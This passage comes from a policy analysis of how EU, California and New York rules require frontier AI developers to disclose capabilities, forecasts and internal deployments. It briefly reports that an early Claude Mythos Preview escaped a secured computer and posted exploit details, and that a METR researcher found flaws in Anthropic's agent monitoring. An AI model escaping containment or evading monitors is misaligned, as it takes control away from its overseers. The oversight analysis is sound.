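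A company that follows the Code's safety chapter writes a Framework, which explains how it will judge and reduce risks, and sends an unredacted copy to the Commission's AI Office. It also writes a Model Report for each model, due by the time the model goes on the market. The report must describe the model's abilities in general terms and include all test results relevant to systemic risk. It must also explain how testers elicited those abilities and give at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. If the AI Office thinks the company is acting in good faith, it can accept an interim report and wait up to 15 business days for the full one. The company updates the reports for its most capable models on the market at least every six months, unless their abilities haven't changed or it will release a better model within a month. The company publishes only a summary,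 and only if that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

California's *SB 53* (2025) covers companies that train a model with more than 10^26 calculations, but most of its requirements apply only to those with over $500 million in yearly revenue. These larger companies must publish a framework and, when they release a model, a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that the company chooses.

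California exempts the summaries of internal use from its public records law, so the public never sees them. From January 2027 the office will publish a yearly report, but according to a California State Legislature analysis, it will contain anonymized and aggregated information about safety incidents. The summaries can therefore shorten the disclosure lag for a few state officials, but not for the public.

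New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies much of the Californian text but is stricter in places. A company that wants a different reporting schedule needs the state's agreement. Large developers must also register, and they face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The governor signed the final amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Legislature lists 1 January 2027 as the effective date, so the act hasn't yet produced any reports.

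| | EU Code | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services |
| At release | Full Model Report to the office | Public summary of risk assessments | Public summary of risk assessments |
| Between releases | Updates every six months for top models on the market | Summary of internal-use risk every three months | Summary of internal-use risk every three months |
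| Serious incidents | 2 to 15 days | 15 days | 72 hours |

Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

### A duty to forecast

Of the three, only the EU Code requires companies to write down a forecast. Each company sorts the risks from its models into tiers. Under Measure 1.1, it must estimate when it will "have a model that exceeds the highest systemic risk tier already reached" by its existing models. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the company must explain its assumptions and uncertainties. Because the rule is about when the company will have such a model, it applies even if the company never plans to sell it. The company's Model Reports must also describe the techniques it intends to use over the next six months and how its more advanced models may differ in ability.

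These documents could become the dated insider forecasts that outsiders have lacked. However, companies define the tiers themselves, and a company doesn't have to forecast a leap within a tier it has already reached. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, and a later model could be far better at hacking without exceeding that tier. The Code also doesn't limit how wide a range of dates can be. A company must reassess its Framework once a year, or sooner if it has reason to think the Framework is out of date. At the current pace, time horizons grow about tenfold in a year.

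Little is public about what companies have forecast under this rule. METR published a sample framework in August 2025 with a section headed "Estimated timelines to higher tiers", but companies have to fill in the dates themselves. A company can leave those dates out of its public summary to protect commercial information. The closest public equivalents are OpenAI's warnings that its models were nearing the High level in biology and cybersecurity, which included no dates or probabilities. A Framework that followed Measure 1.1 would have to add a timeline and the reasoning behind it.

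A taskforce of the Code's signatories, chaired by the AI Office, discussed these forecasts at its third meeting, in March 2026. Digital Watch's *EU advances GPAI framework with focus on forecasting systemic risks* reports that the Commission was considering combining forecasts from across the industry to get a broader view of trends in computing power, algorithms and data. The article also describes the estimates of when a company will exceed its highest tier as a proposal, but the Code had required them since July 2025. The idea of combining forecasts was newer, although the Code already allowed companies to use joint forecasts.

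The taskforce met again on 17 July. According to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026), it discussed copyright, how to monitor models after release, and when a company may cite a competitor's unsafe release to justify its own. CADE's account doesn't mention pooled forecasts.

Pooling companies' forecasts would help because officials need to know when any company will cross a threshold. The chance that at least one will do so by a given date can be much higher than any single company's forecast suggests. Suppose five companies each give themselves a 20 percent chance of reaching a dangerous level within a year. If their chances are independent, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8^5, or 67 percent. The true figure would be lower, since the companies use similar methods and tend to succeed or fail together.

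Averaging the forecasts could hide the most important one. If four companies say 10 percent and a fifth, which has a new training method, says 80 percent, the average is 24 percent. An official who saw only the average would not know that one company had good reason to expect a breakthrough. The AI Office would therefore need the separate forecasts even if it published only a combined one.

The AI Office would also need people with time to study the disclosures. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter warned that it was "nobody's job" at the AI Office to follow the frontier of AI development. They recommended a safety team of 100 and a foresight unit staffed by people with a strong record of technical work on frontier models.

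### Reporting intervals and real lags

Claude Mythos Preview's test results became public 42 days after Anthropic began wider internal use of the model. If a company reports every three months and a 42-day lag starts at a time unrelated to that schedule, the lag has only about a 46 percent chance of including a report date.

Whether the state would have learned of Mythos Preview before the public did depends on Anthropic's actual reporting schedule. If the company reported at the end of each calendar quarter, a summary would have been due on 31 March, 35 days after wider internal use began and a week before publication. If it reported in mid-February and mid-May, the state would have learned of the model from the press.

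A seven-month lag like GPT-4's always includes at least two quarterly reports, and a ten-month lag like the one Shlegeris counts for o1 includes at least three. Both models predate the rules, but a company that kept a model secret for that long today would have to report on its internal use several times, provided it had assessed the risk.

The EU's six-month updates are less useful here because they cover models already on the market. An update would still have to describe how the company's next models may differ, and at least one update would normally fall within a seven-month lag. But a company whose released models haven't changed doesn't have to provide an update, even if it has a much better model in-house.

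Even if a quarterly report fully described a company's best model, officials would fall up to three months behind before the next one arrived. Time horizons now grow by a factor of about 1.8 in three months.

### Would a risk summary have mentioned the ability?

In SB 53, California's legislators wrote that greater awareness of "frontier AI capabilities" would benefit public trust. Yet the quarterly summaries concern catastrophic risk, which the law defines narrowly as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

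Many abilities that have surprised people fall outside this definition. A company wouldn't have to mention that its model could win gold at the mathematics olympiad or make progress on the Riemann hypothesis, because neither is a plausible route to a catastrophe of this kind.

Mythos Preview's hacking skills are a harder case. The definition covers attacks that a model carries out largely by itself, but it covers expert help to humans only for weapons, not for hacking. The quarterly summary also covers only internal use. Anthropic could have concluded that its own employees were very unlikely to cause a billion-dollar attack, and a short summary of that conclusion could have omitted how many exploits the model had written.

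A careful assessment would probably have mentioned the leap in ability, as Anthropic's risk report did in April. But SB 53 requires only a summary of the assessment, so officials might not have learned of the leap.

Incident reports might not have helped either. An early version of Mythos Preview escaped from a secured computer and posted details of its exploit online. California counts a model deceiving its developer as a critical safety incident only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to produce such behavior. A simulated user had told the model to escape, so Anthropic could have argued that the incident was exempt.

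The EU's Model Reports are much more likely to reveal an ability than the brief summaries California officials get, because the reports describe what the model can do and include the test results. But EU officials usually don't get the reports until the model is released, while the California summaries may arrive months earlier.

### Models that stay inside the company

In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) examine how these rules and a US Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, treat a model that only its developer uses. They find that all four leave it partly unclear which internal models are covered, do not easily keep up with models that change constantly, and give officials no independent way to learn what a company has.

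The Senate bill most clearly leaves out models that stay inside a company. It bans companies from deploying a model that breaks its rules, but defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the company. California and New York cover internal use by requiring a company to explain how it reviews risks before using a model "extensively" in-house, but neither state defines "extensively."

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models apply when a company places one on the market. But under one of its recitals, a model counts as on the market once its developer builds it into an AI system and puts that system into service, which can include the company's own use. Kwon and Casper think this would cover most working internal models. They also say that detailed Model Reports are due only at market placement, which leaves officials with the more general Framework for internal models. These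 two points are hard to reconcile. If internal use counts as placing a model on the market, the AI Office could perhaps demand a Model Report as soon as employees start relying on the model. An official ruling to that effect would shorten the disclosure lag more than anything now in the Code.

Even a covered model can become more capable than its last assessment showed. Kwon and Casper describe a model that a company assesses in January, then fine-tunes daily throughout February and gives new tools. By March it may be much more capable, but the company can treat each change as too small to report. All three sets of rules let the developer judge which changes are important, at least between scheduled reports.

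Officials also can't ask about a model they don't know exists. They hear about public models from users, researchers and competitors as well as from the company, but those outsiders can't report on an internal model they haven't seen. New York's register will list the companies officials can ask, but not the models those companies have. Neither state requires companies to submit the data behind their summaries, and neither has a way to check the summaries. California protects some employees who report dangers, but they must first recognize the problem and then accept the risk to their careers.

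Kwon and Casper suggest that disclosure duties could depend on how a model is used, such as whether the company relies on its work or gives it access to sensitive infrastructure. Officials would still need the company to tell them about these uses. It would be easier to check a rule that requires a report once a company has used a set total of computing power to run a model, but computing power is only a rough guide to risk. Kwon and Casper also suggest adding test data and methods to the confidential quarterly reports, or having companies keep logs that inspectors can audit.

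### Regular test scores for internal models

In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) propose a list of questions for companies to answer about any model that does sensitive work internally, such as AI research, even if customers can use it too. The questions cover usage, safeguards, governance and abilities. On abilities, a company would report its internal models' scores on a few public tests relevant to automating AI research, such as RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro. It would also describe broadly how these models differ from its public ones, including any leap in an area such as hacking, and say what share of its internal computing power it uses to run them.

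The companies would report test scores after every major internal update or every 90 days, whichever came first. For Mythos Preview, a report would have been due soon after internal use began, rather than at the end of the quarter. The scores might have revealed little about its hacking skills, because RE-Bench measures AI research and SWE-Bench Pro measures programming. The broader question would have covered hacking directly. The scores and the question might both have failed to reveal the mathematical ability of OpenAI's olympiad model, unless the company considered mathematics a relevant area.

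Charnock and colleagues accept that the two tests may soon be too easy for the best models. They also identify four questions that they think would bring large benefits with little burden on companies. These include the question about broad differences in ability, but not the test scores. A company can describe a difference in a paragraph, whereas running difficult tests reliably takes a lot of computing power and careful work. But a description such as "somewhat better at hacking" is much harder to check than a score.

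New scores every 90 days would also let outside forecasters extend a trend that includes internal models, instead of waiting for METR to publish a chart.

The researchers prefer a separate, regular report to an extra chapter in system cards, since a company may use a model internally for months without releasing anything. The public would get a general version, while regulators and trusted evaluators would get the details. The researchers acknowledge that such a report would be hard to verify without access to the models. But they think companies have only weak incentives to mislead, because false statements would remain on record and could be used against them later. That seems optimistic, since a record deters dishonesty only if someone eventually finds out the truth, and both state laws excuse false statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith.

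### Assessors inside the companies

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI started letting outsiders inspect them directly. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* on 15 October that it had given six METR employees access similar to its own staff's. It compared them to the examiners regulators station inside banks. METR decides what to publish, and Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto the reports. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

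OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works on an agreed set of topics and publishes its own findings. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask an assessor to delay publication.

Unlike a written summary, assessors like these can check a company's claims against its data, notice that nobody has run an important test, and learn about a model while it is still changing. Charnock and colleagues give an example from before these arrangements, in which David Rein of METR spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Access can also change experts' minds about the pace of progress, as it did when METR's team found an acceleration at Anthropic that it hadn't expected.

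The public benefits less, because Anthropic's redactions let readers learn METR's conclusion about that acceleration but not check much of the reasoning. A conclusion may still be enough to prevent surprises. If METR can say that an unreleased model is well above the trend, people can prepare for it without knowing how Anthropic trained it. Delays do more damage than redactions. A two-month delay, for instance, would be longer than the 42-day wait for Mythos Preview's results.

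The comparison with banks also has limits. Bank examiners work for governments that can punish a bank, whereas METR is a nonprofit that both companies invited in. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require companies to describe how they use outside evaluators, but not to give evaluators this kind of access.

Companies can also tell a government about an ability without telling anyone else. Before the public knew, OpenAI and Anthropic told the US government about cryptographic weaknesses they had found. According to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026), the National Security Agency asked both companies to pause this research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency.

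On 5 December the companies published their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. They announced no pause, but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They also said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

In this case, officials learned of an important ability early because companies chose to tell them. But under the rules in Europe, California and New York, regular reports go to other bodies, and a summary of risks from internal use might never have mentioned cryptography. The joint statement also shows that a company can reveal an ability without revealing what the model found. People now know to take AI seriously in cryptography, even though they can't see the attacks.

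Shafi Goldwasser, a leading cryptographer, supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), she argues that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. If she is right, secrecy gives defenders some time to repair their systems, but they can't count on much.

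### Objections and replies

Companies object that disclosure would give away trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues agree that details such as how a company divides its computing power could reveal its research strategy, or alert competitors to a new training run long before release. They suggest giving sensitive details to regulators first and publishing them after a short delay. Kwon and Casper point out that banks, nuclear plants and drug companies already share secrets with their regulators under confidentiality rules. The two state laws let companies redact trade secrets from published documents, but generally require them to explain each redaction and keep the original for five years.

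The objection that disclosure helps competitors is much weaker for test scores than for training methods, because a score shows what a model can do but not how its developer built it. A high score can still help a competitor by proving that a goal is reachable. OpenAI's olympiad result, for example, showed other companies that a general model could learn to write difficult proofs.

Disclosure could also help attackers. They could learn what to avoid from a detailed account of a company's monitoring, and what to steal from a report that named its best hacking model. California limits access to the quarterly summaries to officials who need to know, and Charnock and colleagues recommend the secure document systems that auditors already use. These measures reduce the danger, but every additional copy still has to be protected. That is a good reason to leave the details of safeguards out of reports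 about ability, since forecasters and most officials don't need them.

A third worry is that companies would race harder if they could see how far ahead their competitors were. If a company learned that a competitor had moved much of its computing power to internal AI research, it might do the same. Charnock and colleagues propose giving such figures only to regulators, or to evaluators who have signed confidentiality agreements. Secrecy wouldn't remove the pressure, though, because companies already act on rumors about each other and may overestimate a competitor's lead.

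Competitors can also use a company's disclosure of weak safeguards as an excuse, arguing that their own equally weak ones add little danger. The AI Office told signatories in July that companies should rely on such arguments only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards.

Companies can shape forecasts to suit their interests. They may give an early date for a powerful model to impress investors, or a late one to delay questions about whether safeguards are ready. A cautious legal department might prefer a range so wide that it is unlikely to be wrong. The Code gives honest forecasters some protection by stating that information about future developments is "subject to change". It also tells companies to consider the accuracy of similar past assessments when deciding how large a safety margin to leave.

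Regulators could go further and score the forecasts. If a company gave each of ten independent events a 20 percent chance and six of them happened, bad luck would be an unlikely explanation, because with honest forecasts six or more would happen less than 1 percent of the time. But a company may cross only one or two important thresholds a year, so such a record could take many years to build. Forecasts of ordinary test scores over the next three months would provide one much sooner and would be harder to keep vague.

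Disclosure could even make companies measure less. If staff know they must report bad findings, they have a reason not to look too closely. Charnock and colleagues raise this concern about internal governance and reply that confidential reviews make companies less defensive. The same concern applies to capability tests. SB 53 requires a summary of "any" assessment of internal risk, so a company with fewer assessments has less to report. The law limits this incentive by requiring companies to follow their own published frameworks. The EU Code limits it further by having companies decide in advance when during a model's development they will test it.

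Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that the law does too little and that "mere transparency is insufficient". Even a fully informed official may have no power to stop a dangerous release. That is a serious weakness in a safety law, but the information is just as useful to people who need to prepare.

### Which remedy fits which problem

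The proposals differ in whether they address missing forecasts, missing measurements or missing disclosure:

| What was missing | Remedies | What could still cause surprise |
|---|---|---|
| A forecast | EU timeline estimates, pooled forecasts, a foresight unit | Abilities with no tier, and leaps within a tier |
| A measurement | Tests at fixed points, regular scores for internal models, assessors who can ask for new tests | Abilities that nobody thinks to test |
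| Disclosure | Model Reports, quarterly summaries, whistleblower protection, registration | Redacted findings, and changes between reports |

Most of the law written so far addresses missing disclosure. This is the easiest problem to solve by law, because the information already exists and a company only has to hand it over. Under such a law, officials would have learned of GPT-4's abilities months earlier, if the reports had described them.

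A legal duty to forecast can make a company record its reasoning and state how uncertain it is, even though it can't make an ability predictable. Even an admission that the company doesn't know would be useful to officials. If several companies gave very wide ranges for the same ability, governments would have grounds to prepare for it early instead of waiting for a better estimate.

Governments can also supply missing measurements themselves, as the UK's AISI does, but they may also publish results after a delay, as AISI did with its revised estimate of progress in hacking. A rule that covered only companies would not prevent such delays.

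Neither the Code's list of contents for Model Reports nor the two states' lists for release reports includes the date a company first saw an ability. Adding it would take little work, because companies already keep dated test results, and it would reveal little about how they train their models. A company could still keep an ability secret until release, but outsiders could then work out how long the company had known about it.
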